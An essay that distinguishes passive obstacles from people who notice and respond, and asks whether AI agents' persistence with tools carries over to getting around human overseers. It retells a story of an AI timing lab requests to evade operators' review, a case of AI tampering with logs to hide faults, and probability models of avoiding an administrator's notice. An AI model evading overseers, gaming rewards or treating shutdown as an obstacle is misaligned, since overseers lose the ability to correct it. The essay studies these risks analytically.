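# Persistence against passive obstacles and against people who respond

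## What is the difference between an obstacle and an opponent?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, such as opening files, running commands, sending messages and reading the results. When something goes wrong, agents often keep going. If a tool breaks, they look for another, and if a test fails, they rewrite the code and run it again. Some people who study the risks of AI think this is an early form of the persistence that would make a system dangerous, since a system trying to gain control over people would also have to keep going after setbacks. Others reply that people, unlike broken tools, can see what someone is doing and act to stop it, so skill with tools is poor evidence of skill against people. The disagreement depends on a distinction between obstacles and opponents that is much older than AI.

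Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise last year's complaints, and the agent gets an error when it requests a file of customer records it needs. In the first version of this example, an employee deleted the file in the spring to free disk space. The agent searches other folders, finds an old backup and finishes the summary. If there had been no backup, the agent could have tried a dozen more places, in any order and at any speed, without making the records harder to find.

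In the second version, the agent gets the same error, but this time because an administrator saw the request, thought an AI agent shouldn't see customer records, and withdrew its access. When the agent searches other folders, the administrator, who is now watching the logs, sees the search and locks the backup too. If the agent then asks a colleague for a copy, the colleague may already have been warned, and by tomorrow the company may have a new rule for all its agents.

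When the agent meets the first error, it may have no way to tell whether it faces an obstacle or an opponent. The difference appears only after its next move, because an opponent reacts to that move and would have reacted differently to another.

*Persistence* means continuing to pursue an outcome after setbacks, by trying again or by finding another route. The agent persists in both versions. The deleted file is a *passive obstacle*, which does not change in response to attempts to get past it. The administrator is an example of *adaptive opposition*, in which people, or systems acting for them, notice an attempt and change what they do next in response. Many of the barriers that agents meet at work are of a third kind, *static restrictions*, which are rules or blocks that people set in advance and do not adjust while the agent works. If the company had closed the customer folder to all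 agents a year ago and nobody had thought about it since, the agent would face a passive obstacle that people created.

A passive obstacle can change, as long as the changes don't depend on what the agent does. A server that fails one request in five at random is passive, because it would fail just as often whatever the agent did. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework* treats "nature" as a special agent that has no preferences and does not act strategically, though it may act at random. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) takes its examples from forecasting and finance, where a forecast does not affect the weather but traders in a stock market react to what other traders do. The distinction does not depend on whether a person is involved. An administrator on holiday is a passive obstacle if only the rules she left behind are in the agent's way. A program that reads the logs and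 tightens those rules on her behalf is adaptive opposition, even though she is away.

### Four things an opponent can do

Opponents differ from passive obstacles in several abilities, and these can come apart.

Unlike a passive obstacle, an opponent can notice what an agent is doing. An administrator can know that someone has asked for a file, whereas an empty folder stays the same whether or not anyone looks in it. Noticing depends on logs and alarms and on somebody having time to read them, so a person with full power to stop an agent may be no obstacle until she notices it.

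An opponent can respond, which means changing the situation while the attempt is still going on. Something can detect an attempt without responding to it, as when a camera records a burglary on a tape nobody watches.

An opponent can learn across attempts. The administrator uses what they learn on Monday to change the defence on Tuesday, so the next agent may face a barrier that was changed in response to the first agent's failure or success.

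An opponent can also anticipate what the agent will do. The administrator, for example, can lock the backup before the agent thinks of looking for it. This requires an *opponent model*, a representation of what the other party knows, wants and will do. The other three abilities require less, because they deal with what has already happened.

Computer security makes a similar distinction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "advanced persistent threat" for the most capable kind of intruder. Among other traits, such an adversary pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. The definition requires both, so a group that tried the same trick every day for a year would meet the first condition but not the second. NIST evidently did not think "persistent" already covered adaptation, though a definition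 cannot settle whether the two traits come from one ability.

### Degrees of responsiveness

Most real defences fall between the empty folder and the watchful administrator. A locked door has none of the four abilities. A login page that blocks an account after five wrong passwords detects one kind of event and responds in one way, but it doesn't learn. A spam filter that engineers retrain every week on the latest messages does learn, but with a delay, so a sender who finds a gap can use it until the next round of training. A watchful person has all four abilities and can also invent a response that nobody had planned.

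Whether a defence is an obstacle or an opponent depends as much on the time scale as on the type of defence. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its central computers were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could write someone else's account number onto his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others. After at least two criminal trials and much bad publicity, the bank began checking every withdrawal online, which ended the scheme. On any given night, the thief faced a fixed restriction that he could study at leisure, but over a longer period he faced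 a bank that could notice the fraud and change the system.

Theorists of online learning, the part of machine-learning theory that deals with making repeated choices and improving on the results, have defined degrees of this kind exactly. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) analyse a setting in which a player chooses one action per round and sees only the loss, between 0 and 1, that an adversary attaches to it. They grade adversaries by memory. An adversary with memory m sets the loss from the player's current action and the m actions before it. An adversary with m = 0 is "oblivious", like the weather. If m has no limit, the loss in any round can depend on everything the player has done so far.

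Theorists usually score a player by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss the best single action would have incurred if the adversary had behaved the same way. This makes sense against an oblivious adversary. Against one that reacts, the comparison is unrealistic, because different moves would have drawn different responses. A player can even have low regret by provoking the adversary into punishing every option equally, since no alternative would then have done better. Arora and colleagues therefore propose *policy regret*, which compares the player's loss with the loss from playing a single action from the start, including the effect of the reactions that action would have drawn.

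Their first theorem uses an adversary that behaves much like the administrator and responds only to the player's opening move. If the player opens with a certain action, y, they lose 1 in every later round whatever they do. Otherwise they lose nothing in later rounds. A player who opens with y half the time should expect to lose about 500 over 1,000 rounds, while one who had stuck to any other action would have lost nothing. For every player, however sophisticated, some adversary of this sort exists, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall per round will shrink towards zero. Ordinary regret in the same game is exactly zero, so it doesn't measure this loss.

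The result changes if the adversary remembers only the player's last m actions, because the player can then repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than m and count the average loss as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only that action, so its reaction has settled and the player can measure it. In the standard problem of choosing among a fixed number of options, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, while ordinary regret grows with the square root of T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, both small relative to a million. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) takes the same approach to games in which the players see only part of the situation. The adversary chooses its next policy by applying a fixed rule to the learner's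 last m policies, so its response stops changing once the learner has used the same policy for m rounds.

So an opponent with a short memory and a fixed rule is close to a passive obstacle, at least for someone who can play many rounds. Responsiveness involves more than memory, though. The adversary in the first theorem never forgets, yet it is as simple as a login page that permanently locks an account. Arora and colleagues also treat an ordinary penalty for switching between actions as an adversary with a memory of one round, though no one is opposing the player. At the other extreme, they describe an adversary that runs a copy of the player's own algorithm and sets each option's loss in proportion to the chance that the player will choose it. The player's choices drift towards an even spread and total losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, although the average loss per round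 from sticking to any one option would have kept falling. This adversary has the advantage because it uses an exact model of the player to anticipate the player's behaviour.

### Older statements of the distinction

In *On War*, written in the early nineteenth century, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the distinction to explain why war is neither an art nor a science. He argued that in the mechanical arts the will works on inanimate matter, and in the fine arts it works on human minds and feelings, which are alive but passive and yielding. War directs the will "against a living and reacting force". This puts people on the passive side whenever they do not resist. Clausewitz complained that earlier theory had dealt with fortifications, weapons and other material things, and had treated war as "a one-sided activity only". He thought that laws modelled on those of dead matter would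 lead commanders into constant error. He extended the point beyond bloodshed by comparing war to competition in business.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, distinguished "the passive resistance of nature" from "the active resistance of an opponent". In *Progress and Entropy*, from the early 1950s, he illustrated the difference with two devils from theology that a scientist might face. The Augustinian devil is mere disorder. It may take all our resources to find out how it works, but it will not then change its ways to confuse us. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so he keeps his policy secret, bluffs, and changes the policy when he sees that we are close to discovering it. Wiener had come to the subject through his work on a wartime machine for aiming anti-aircraft guns, which the historian Peter Galison describes in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi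 and Galison, 2003). A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so Wiener tried to predict each pilot's course from that pilot's recent movements, but his device never managed to predict more than a few seconds ahead.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener argued that a physicist's best moments decide how good his work is, because he can take his time and nature won't adapt to his methods. A chess player is limited by his worst moments, since an alert adversary will punish a single mistake. Wiener said his own chess suffered from carelessness at critical instants. He also wrote that when a physicist crosses one mountain range and sees another, nobody has put it there to frustrate him. He found living nature a harder case, because a germ that medicine seems to have conquered may mutate, and its new traits can look like a deliberate countermove even though the germ has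 no intentions.

Anderson and his co-author Roger Needham applied the contrast to cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which computers establish who is who. Despite the protocols' small size, researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones, in one case seventeen years after publication. Anderson and Needham blamed the conditions protocols have to work in. An engineer ordinarily guards against chance, programming what they call Murphy's computer, after the saying that whatever can go wrong will. A protocol designer has to assume that an enemy controls the network, and this "Satan's computer" gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The bank fraud shows the difference. A designer who thought only about accidents could reasonably ignore the possibility of a card carrying one customer's account number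 beside another customer's valid PIN, because an accident would hardly ever produce it, but the thief produced that combination on purpose, as often as he liked.

These writers leaned different ways on whether skill against one kind of resistance carries over to the other, and none of them tested it. Wiener thought the two called for conflicting habits. In his view, a scientist who trusts nature to be honest is easily duped in war and politics, and a detective's suspicion, brought into the laboratory, wastes effort on tricks that nobody is playing. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer, where an adversary causes the faults, would help with Murphy's, where they happen by accident. They made no claim about whether experience with accidental faults helps against adversaries, which is what matters for an agent whose record consists of broken tools and missing files.

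It is therefore an open question whether AI agents need only one capacity to get past both passive obstacles and people who notice, respond and learn. Getting past people may take a second capacity that work on passive obstacles neither requires nor reveals. A separate question is whether an AI *takeover*, in which a system or group of systems gains control that people can no longer reverse, would need that second capacity.

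## Is getting around people the same skill as getting around things?

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, treats getting around people and getting around things as one skill. Soares was responding to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those worried about "agents" would change their minds. At the time, AI systems did badly at long projects, such as a large engineering job of a new kind or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed little behaviour that looked like desire. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact, so engineers who got AI to finish long projects would also get AI that acts as though it wants things.

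Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which describes what a system does and leaves open what goes on inside it. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. This is close to persistence, but it requires the ability to reach the outcome as well as the disposition to keep trying. A system that tries a thousand routes and fails at all of them is persistent, but it doesn't want anything in Soares's sense.

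Soares argues that nobody can observe the whole world, so in any long task something will go wrong that nobody planned for. A system that gives up or drifts towards a new target at every setback won't finish, so the systems that do finish will tend to be those that can work out what has gone wrong, get past it and return to the target. Soares calls such a system a "robust generalist wrench-remover", after the wrenches that reality throws into plans. He then argues, more briefly, that the target needn't be the one its trainers had in mind. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and later invented birth control. If people discover that a wrench-remover is pursuing the wrong target and try to shut it down, they become "just another wrench" for it to get past.

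Soares used the example of a scientist running experiments in an earlier comment to explain why a system can't practically avoid all this by planning everything in advance. The right next experiment depends on how the last one came out, so a complete plan would have to cover every possible result. If each of six experiments could come out in ten ways, the plan would need a million branches, and the planner would have to work out the meaning of results that never occur. Thinking about results on the spot, as they occur, takes far less work.

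These early steps don't require the wrenches to respond. A failed experiment and a missing file are passive obstacles, and a system could become very good at removing them without meeting anyone who was trying to stop it. The last step brings in people who notice and react, and Soares offers no separate argument for it. An example he mentions in passing may explain why he sees no gap there. A chess program can win however its opponent moves, and he counts this as a limited kind of wanting. On this view, the opponent's reply is just the next position the program has to steer from. That works very well in chess because the rules define every reply the opponent could make.

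The last step also combines two claims, that the system could get past people who want to stop it and that it would try. The first can be true without the second, just as a locksmith can open the neighbours' doors but doesn't. A later review of the post lists three ways people might escape the conclusion, all of which concern the second claim. An AI might want to finish its task but also want to act with integrity, strongly enough that it chooses integrity when the two conflict. Its designers might shape its wants so that turning on people never looks attractive to it, even in new situations. Or people might decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep a person in the loop. An AI of either of the first two kinds might still be able to outmanoeuvre its operators.

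### A delay with people behind it

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay from earlier in 2023, Soares imagines how an AI might get around people without setting out to. The AI is designing a microscopic artificial organism and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory staffed by humans. Its developers have trained it against deception, so its reasoning stops whenever it begins to look deceptive. It has also learned useful habits from other work, such as simplifying a plan to look for flaws and translating a hard problem into an abstract form that is easier to solve.

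While checking an unusually long batch of instructions, the AI finds that longer batches have led to longer delays, and that the delays grow faster than the length. It calculates that if the trend continues, this batch has a more than 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. In fact the operators cause the delays by stopping to read long batches, which they sometimes discard. The AI doesn't remember the discarded batches because its developers, following earlier proposals for making AI accept interruption, kept those cases out of its memory. It also can't consider that someone may be reviewing its work, because that thought is a first step towards deceiving the reviewer.

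So the AI handles this delay like any other. It finds that novelty predicts delays as well as length does, and that the style of the operators' questions that day does too. Then its reasoning keeps stalling, so a part of the system that deals with stalled work tries translating the problem into a network of points and weighted links, a format it has used for strategy games and for routing computer traffic. Some of the points represent operators, and some of the weights represent how carefully each operator tends to check. A brute-force search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long batch only after about a dozen much smaller requests.

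Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real AI reasoning to look like it. He argues that general problem-solving habits can add up to deception even though none of them is deceptive, and that developers can't train those habits away without crippling the AI. *Truth and advantage*, a response to a draft of *AI safety seems hard to measure*, makes the broader claim that it is hard to stop an AI from using an advantageous fact it knows. It suggests that the reasons are similar to those that make it hard to stop an AI from noticing truths relevant to its objectives, but offers little defence of the comparison.

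The story does show how skill with things could carry over to people. The AI gets around human oversight using methods from network routing, with no idea of what the operators believe or fear. But these operators are unusually easy to get around, because their habits stay the same while the AI studies them. Nobody at the laboratory mentions that the big batches now arrive on the same weekday, after a series of small ones, and nobody changes the checking rota. Real operators might well miss the pattern for a while. The story ends before any of them learns anything, so it supports Soares's claim for people who keep to a routine but leaves open what would happen with people who change theirs.

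### Is adapting to obstacles a kind of wanting?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the debate under the long-horizon post that Soares was using the wrong sense of "wanting". Suppose someone asks a language model how to achieve X given everything that has gone wrong so far. The model will suggest a way around the difficulties, and with the right tools it will often carry it out. By Soares's definition, it wants X. But if the person asks for Y the next morning, the model will pursue Y. Whoever writes the prompt controls what the model wants, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought the argument got most of its force from switching between these two senses, which he called a "sleight of hand".

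He expected AI systems to come to want things. In his view, a system that earns high reward across many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that regularly comes with it. He attributed this tendency to general competence under training, not to long tasks in particular, and thought researchers learn something about it every time they train a new model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the danger depends on people failing to notice or control what an AI wants, but he didn't want that failure written into the definition. He preferred to settle whether ability at long tasks goes together with wanting before asking whether people can see and steer the wants. He thought language models already wanted things to some degree when a surrounding program kept prompting them towards a goal. He said a model that wanted only what its prompt told it to want,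 and whose written reasoning showed this, would be very safe and would still count as wanting. His research was about what happens when the written reasoning stops being a faithful record.

Another participant doubted that the AI itself had to pursue the long-term goal. In a six-month project, for example, a person could review each hour of the agent's work and score it by how well it seems to serve the final objective. The agent would learn to take steps that the reviewer will approve. The project would head for a distant outcome, but the agent would be more like a short-sighted employee whom a manager keeps pointing in the right direction. The participant conceded that this picture would be less convincing if the agent's capabilities came mostly from heavy reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for results.

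Christiano's objection applies fully to a model's disposition to get around people, but hardly at all to its ability to do so. A model that follows its prompt will not resist the person who changes the prompt, so that person is not an obstacle to it. But if someone prompts it towards a goal that other people oppose, it will adapt to those people as well as it can, and we don't know how well that is. The objection also shows that Soares's word "obstacle" covers two situations that observers could test separately: something standing between the system and its target, and someone changing the target. A participant in the debate described having many desires that work like an apple-pie business, which opens when there is money in pies and closes without a struggle when there isn't. An agent with desires like these could be very persistent about its current task and still be indifferent to losing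 it.

Katja Grace extends the complaint about words in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*. She argues that the several reasons people give for expecting "goal-directed" AI may not all concern the same property. Customers will pay for systems that bring about the results they ask for, but the usual story of catastrophe depends on a much stronger property, utility maximisation. A system that maximises utility scores every possible outcome on a single scale and always takes the action it expects to score best, so it has a reason to control anything that might affect the score, including other people's resources. A less strongly goal-directed system can make some outcome more likely in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to do so.

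Grace's simplest example is a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. No part of it looks for better ways to keep the house tidy, and nothing in it pushes it to become more single-minded. Her example at the other extreme is a thermostat so improved that it buys research and builds a mining empire to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace doubts that the market favours machines like the thermostat. If maximisers cause destruction when their goals are slightly off, they will also cause smaller nuisances, and buyers will notice. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

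Soares's post suggests a reply. He accepts that wanting comes in degrees, and says that the more a system's performance depends on revising long plans when something unexpected happens, the more consistently it will steer things. The reflex machine can't revise plans like this. Grace herself says we shouldn't expect it to find strange new routes to a tidy house, or to seek one reliably in unfamiliar circumstances, so it would fail at the long tasks Soares has in mind.

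Another of Grace's examples is harder to answer. She pictures AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan strategy and forecast how the business will develop, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers didn't build them to behave that way. Walmart's competitors respond to its price cuts, so a system that did this job well would be skilled at dealing with adaptive opposition, yet it might not try to resist its own managers. Whether training and commercial pressures would allow a system to have that skill without resisting its managers is an empirical question. Grace complains that nobody knows how strong the push towards single-minded pursuit is, or how much of it a disaster would require.

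### The chess program and the overturned board

A commenter on Soares's post responded to his remark about chess. A chess program makes excellent long-range plans and carries them out against an opponent doing everything possible to defeat it. But if the opponent flips the board over, swaps two pieces or refuses to move the program's pieces on its turn, the program does nothing about it, because it doesn't represent the game as something happening in a room. The commenter argued that if the program counts as wanting to win, then we can't use wanting, in Soares's sense, to predict anything about how an AI will behave in the real world. If it doesn't count, then a system can make long-term plans without wanting anything.

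Soares had hedged on this point in the post, where he called the difference between chess and messier long tasks one of degree and said that progress was eroding it. He could answer more fully that the difference depends on what the program can represent. On the board, a chess program behaves exactly as his definition requires, and no move by the opponent throws it off course, but it cannot represent a hand reaching across the table. An agent that does a company's paperwork has no such boundary, because it reads the file system, the staff directory and the email announcing that it will be switched off on Friday as text, through the same tools.

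The chess program still counts against any simple version of the one-capacity view, because it has only one of two skills that people usually have together. It is far better than any human at outmanoeuvring an opponent, but it can't cope with the most trivial passive obstacle outside the game. A person who had learned to play that well would also know what to do about a missing pawn. Great skill against opponents can therefore exist without general skill with passive obstacles, which at least raises the possibility that the reverse is true of some other system.

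### Strategy as a separate power

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several "superpowers" that might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists one as strategizing, "for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". It lists improving one's own intelligence, manipulating people socially, hacking, technology research and economic productivity separately. According to the guide, AI systems might have very different skill profiles. An AI could then be brilliant at research and mediocre at dealing with opponents, so success in the laboratory would be weak evidence of danger in a conflict.

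Bostrom's list supports the two-capacity view less than it first seems to. It separates strategy from engineering, but it puts distant goals and opposition under one heading, much as Soares does. The separate powers also may not stay separate. The guide notes that an AI with some narrow skills could use them to produce others, so one that was good at AI research might build itself social skills. Bostrom makes a similar point about different forms of superintelligence, such as a very fast mind or a very large group of minds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to an earlier chapter, these forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually develop the others. Building a new skill takes time and resources, though, and an AI that has to do so before it can overcome its opponents gives them a chance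 to notice what it is building.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that strategizing is the power in which AI would gain the least advantage over humans. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and other fields, but they think its strategic advantage fades as plans stretch further into the future and involve more people. They compare this to weather forecasting, where an elaborate simulation beats a simple rule of thumb for days to weeks and then does no better. Human affairs become unpredictable in a similar way, partly because they involve many people who are themselves hard to predict. Deep plans of moves and countermoves, which win at chess, would therefore be worth much less outside it.

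Barak and Edelman support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.7, while doctors scored about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They are just as doubtful that greater intelligence helps much with manipulating people, and mention how little it helps in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child.

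Barak and Edelman see training as another obstacle. If an AI gets its reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and every action carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. With a risk of 1% per step, 37% of attempts would survive 100 steps, and about 1 in 23,000 would survive 1,000. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, but nobody can do that with a company or a country. Barak and Edelman also insist that an AI with long-term plans be compared with people who have their own AI engineers and advisers, since those are the rivals it would face. For example, a firm run entirely by AI might compete with one that has a human chief executive and AI staff.

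Critics of the essay found the Swedish figures unconvincing because executives also need experience and abilities that army tests don't capture, and companies are imperfect at choosing them. High pay for people of above-average intelligence could even suggest that intelligence matters a good deal at the top. One critic objected to the comparison with weather because the atmosphere keeps returning to the same range of states, while wealth and technology accumulate, so a planner can aim for more of both without forecasting every event. Barak answered that the predictable part of the future is usually simple enough for simple methods, and that the rest is noise to everyone. The same critic pointed out that social manipulation has had enormous effects throughout history, and that a person ruthless enough to use threats would probably get the toy.

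The weather comparison doesn't suit the question of people and things well, because weather is passive. It becomes unpredictable after a couple of weeks even though nothing in it reacts to the forecaster. Barak and Edelman therefore divide tasks by length and by the number of people involved, and treat responsiveness only as one source of noise. They include hacking among the skills in which AI will surpass humans, and breaking into a defended computer network means facing opponents who adapt. Their argument is compatible with an AI that outwits a security team in an afternoon but has no advantage in a struggle lasting ten years.

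Another reply to the essay describes how short tasks alone could set an AI against people. Suppose a business uses an AI to write code and rewards it when the code seems to run well. The AI can earn reward by writing better code, but also by hiding faults, tampering with the logs or faking reports from users. If the developers discover this some weeks later and train against it, the AI may learn not to tamper. It may instead learn to avoid only the tampering that they would eventually detect, which requires planning over a much longer period than any task it was given. The respondent put the chance of a serious problem of this kind at a very rough 40%, assuming that training methods stayed much the same. In this account, ordinary work gives the AI practice against people who notice and learn. Edelman replied that companies would tolerate tampering only if it were almost perfectly concealed,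 and that some of the damage would probably be discovered and cause alarm.

### Taking the capacity apart

The disagreement is easier to follow if we divide the supposed single skill into parts. In one case, the agent needs a file of customer records that an employee deleted last spring. In another, the file still exists, but an administrator has just withdrawn access to it and is reading the logs.

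An agent has to remember its goal whether the obstacle is a thing or a person. After forty failed commands, for example, it must still remember that it is supposed to be summarising complaints. This part of the skill carries over most easily between the two cases. It is also where ability and disposition are hardest to tell apart, because an agent that stops may have lost track of the task or may have decided that it ought to stop.

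The agent also has to notice when it has failed. This is usually simple with a deleted file, because nobody is using the error message to mislead the agent. But an administrator could let the agent find a folder of invented records and watch what it does with them. The agent would then have failed even though everything it saw indicated success. Agents that have only dealt with errors that weren't meant to deceive them have had no reason to learn suspicion.

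Diagnosis differs more between the two cases. The cause of a passive fault stays in place while the agent runs tests, so the agent can rule out explanations one by one. If the agent tests whether an administrator is responsible, she may learn of the test and change what she does. She also has a reason for what she did. If she thinks that AI agents shouldn't see customer data, she will probably also object to the agent using the backup or the copy on a colleague's laptop, whereas the agent can't infer anything about either copy from the fact that a file was deleted.

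Finding another route takes the same knowledge in both cases, such as where companies keep backups and who might have a copy, but the routes rank differently. Against a passive obstacle, the best route is the quickest or the one most likely to work. The most obvious route may be the worst one to try against the administrator, because she will think of closing it first.

The remaining parts are predicting people, hiding intent and acting without knowing who is watching. An agent has to predict people even when no one opposes it. When it asks a colleague for a copy, it has to guess whether the colleague will answer today and how to word the request. Most office work involves people who are helpful or indifferent, and Clausewitz's yielding minds also belong in this group. The only prediction specific to opponents is how someone will respond to the agent itself while trying to stop it. Experiments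 are needed to show how far that takes a full opponent model, or whether an agent can manage with crude regularities like those in *Deep Deceptiveness*.

Hiding its intent doesn't help an agent find a deleted file, but it may decide whether the administrator agrees to a request. The ability to hide intent might be little more than skill at writing, since calling customer records "last year's test data" takes no more skill than naming them accurately. The disposition to hide it is separate, because an agent could be quite capable of writing a misleading request and still always say plainly what it wants and why.

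Uncertainty about being watched also arises only with opponents. A failed attempt against a passive obstacle wastes some time, but if someone may be reading the logs, the agent could lose its access to everything. If getting caught would be 20 times as bad as getting the file would be good, searching the backup folder is worthwhile only when the chance that someone is watching is below 1 in 21, or a little under 5%. Searching whenever it sees a possible route is sensible when a file is simply missing, and it makes the agent look most persistent at work, but the same habit is reckless around administrators because it would get the agent caught.

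Four of the seven parts are therefore common to both cases, though three of those four change when the obstacle is a person who responds. This doesn't settle whether there are one or two capacities, since someone who can drive a car can learn to drive a lorry without acquiring a second faculty, but it does affect what observers can infer from an agent's record. Getting around broken tools all day is good evidence of an agent's ability in the shared parts and almost no evidence of its ability to hide what it is doing. If the agent stops when the administrator withdraws access, it may have seen no other route, seen one and thought it too risky, or taken her decision as an instruction. How it will behave when it is more capable depends heavily on which explanation is true.

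### The premise about people

Soares's argument can extend from wrenches to people who protest if a good enough general model of the world includes people, a premise he relies on but doesn't state. An agent with such a model wouldn't need a separate skill for dealing with opponents. It would work out that some errors come from failing disks and others from administrators, who can see what it does by reading the logs.

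The premise has considerable merit. People cause much of what happens in an office or a market, so a model that left them out would often be wrong, and its errors can accumulate over a long task. The AI in *Deep Deceptiveness* ends up with a working description of its operators, even though its developers had tried to keep it from thinking about their review at all. This happens because the operators are causing the delays, and any sufficiently careful study of the delays would reveal that.

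But a model can include people in more than one way. A traffic model can predict a jam at nine o'clock without representing what any driver thinks. A somewhat richer model might predict that a particular administrator usually answers tickets before lunch. To outmanoeuvre her, an agent may have to predict what she will do next given what she has seen of its behaviour, so it has to model how she sees it. Working around broken tools never tests this ability, and working with helpful colleagues tests it little, if at all. A model could therefore be excellent at the first two kinds of prediction and poor at the third.

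The words "good enough" also make the premise hard to test. If an agent that is superb with tools keeps losing to people, a defender of the premise can always say that the agent's model wasn't yet good enough. The premise is testable only if it implies that, as systems get better with passive obstacles, they also get better against opponents without separate practice. Even that result would be hard to interpret in language models, because much of the text they learn from is about people predicting, deceiving and catching one another. A language model might get better at both fixing code and fooling an administrator because its training text covers both, without either skill growing out of the other.

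The premise is only about ability, so it doesn't change where the debate over Soares's post left the question of disposition. It may even support his opponents' case for caution. An agent with a poor model of people can't tell a withdrawn permission from a broken disk, so it will treat both as faults to work around. An agent with a good model can recognise that someone has said no. Soares expects such an agent to use that knowledge to get past the person, but if its developers have given it the right dispositions, it can use the same knowledge to recognise when it should stop.

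## Why does trying again help less against someone who notices?

When an agent searches for a missing file, each failed search takes a little time and changes nothing else. But if an administrator is reading the logs, she may stop the agent after any failure. A model with two probabilities shows roughly how much this matters.

Suppose each attempt to get the customer records succeeds with probability p. Against a passive obstacle, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.05, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is about 95%.

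Now suppose the administrator notices each failure with probability d and permanently closes the route the first time she notices one. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and fails and is noticed with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise, the agent can try again with the same odds. The probability that it eventually succeeds is therefore p/(p + (1 − p)d). The table uses p = 0.05 and sets no limit on the number of attempts.

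| Chance she notices a failure (d) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 84% | 16.8 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

At d = 0.2, the first ten attempts give the agent a 19.5% chance of success, and unlimited further attempts add little more than one percentage point. Avoiding notice helps far more, because the odds of success are p/(1 − p) divided by d, so halving d doubles them. To get back to a 95% chance, the agent would need an administrator who notices only about one failure in 361.

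### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, that there is one route, and that a closed route never reopens. The first assumption makes persistence against passive obstacles look more effective than it is. If an employee deleted the only copy of a file, no number of searches will find it. Suppose half of all obstacles are impossible to overcome and each attempt on the other half has a one in ten chance of working, so that the average chance is still 0.05. Sixty attempts then overcome a passive obstacle only 50% of the time, while the figure for an administrator with d = 0.2 falls only from 21% to 18%. Part of the gap between the two in the simple model therefore comes from assuming that enough attempts will overcome any passive obstacle.

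Agents can also learn from failure. If the agent's chance of success starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, it beats the same administrator 45% of the time. If her chance of noticing also rises, by ten points per attempt, the figure drops to 28%.

More routes make persistence useful again if she treats each one separately. With three routes, the agent's chance of success is about 50%, and with 13 it is back to 95%. But if the first failure she notices makes her watch so closely that she catches every later one, three routes give only a 29% chance. If she suspends the agent's account, the other routes add nothing.

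A temporary closure delays the agent. If the route reopens after a week and she has learned nothing, the agent will eventually succeed, after about four closures on average. Success is also final in the model, though in practice someone may discover the copied records and delete them. It is hard to estimate d from real incidents because people can't count the attempts they missed.

### Matching pennies

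The administrator in the model only notices and reacts. An opponent who also anticipates can exploit the agent's habits, as the children's game matching pennies shows. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins. One player, the matcher, wins the other's coin if the two coins match and loses a coin if they differ.

Suppose the agent is the matcher and its opponent plays heads 60% of the time, whatever happens. The agent does best by always playing heads, which will leave it about 20 coins ahead after 100 rounds. It can learn this by playing enough rounds. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 throws only about 3% of the time, so a count of 60 is a fairly strong sign of bias. Even if the opponent is a person, they are a passive obstacle as long as their habit stays fixed, and what the agent learned in the first 100 rounds remains true in the next 100.

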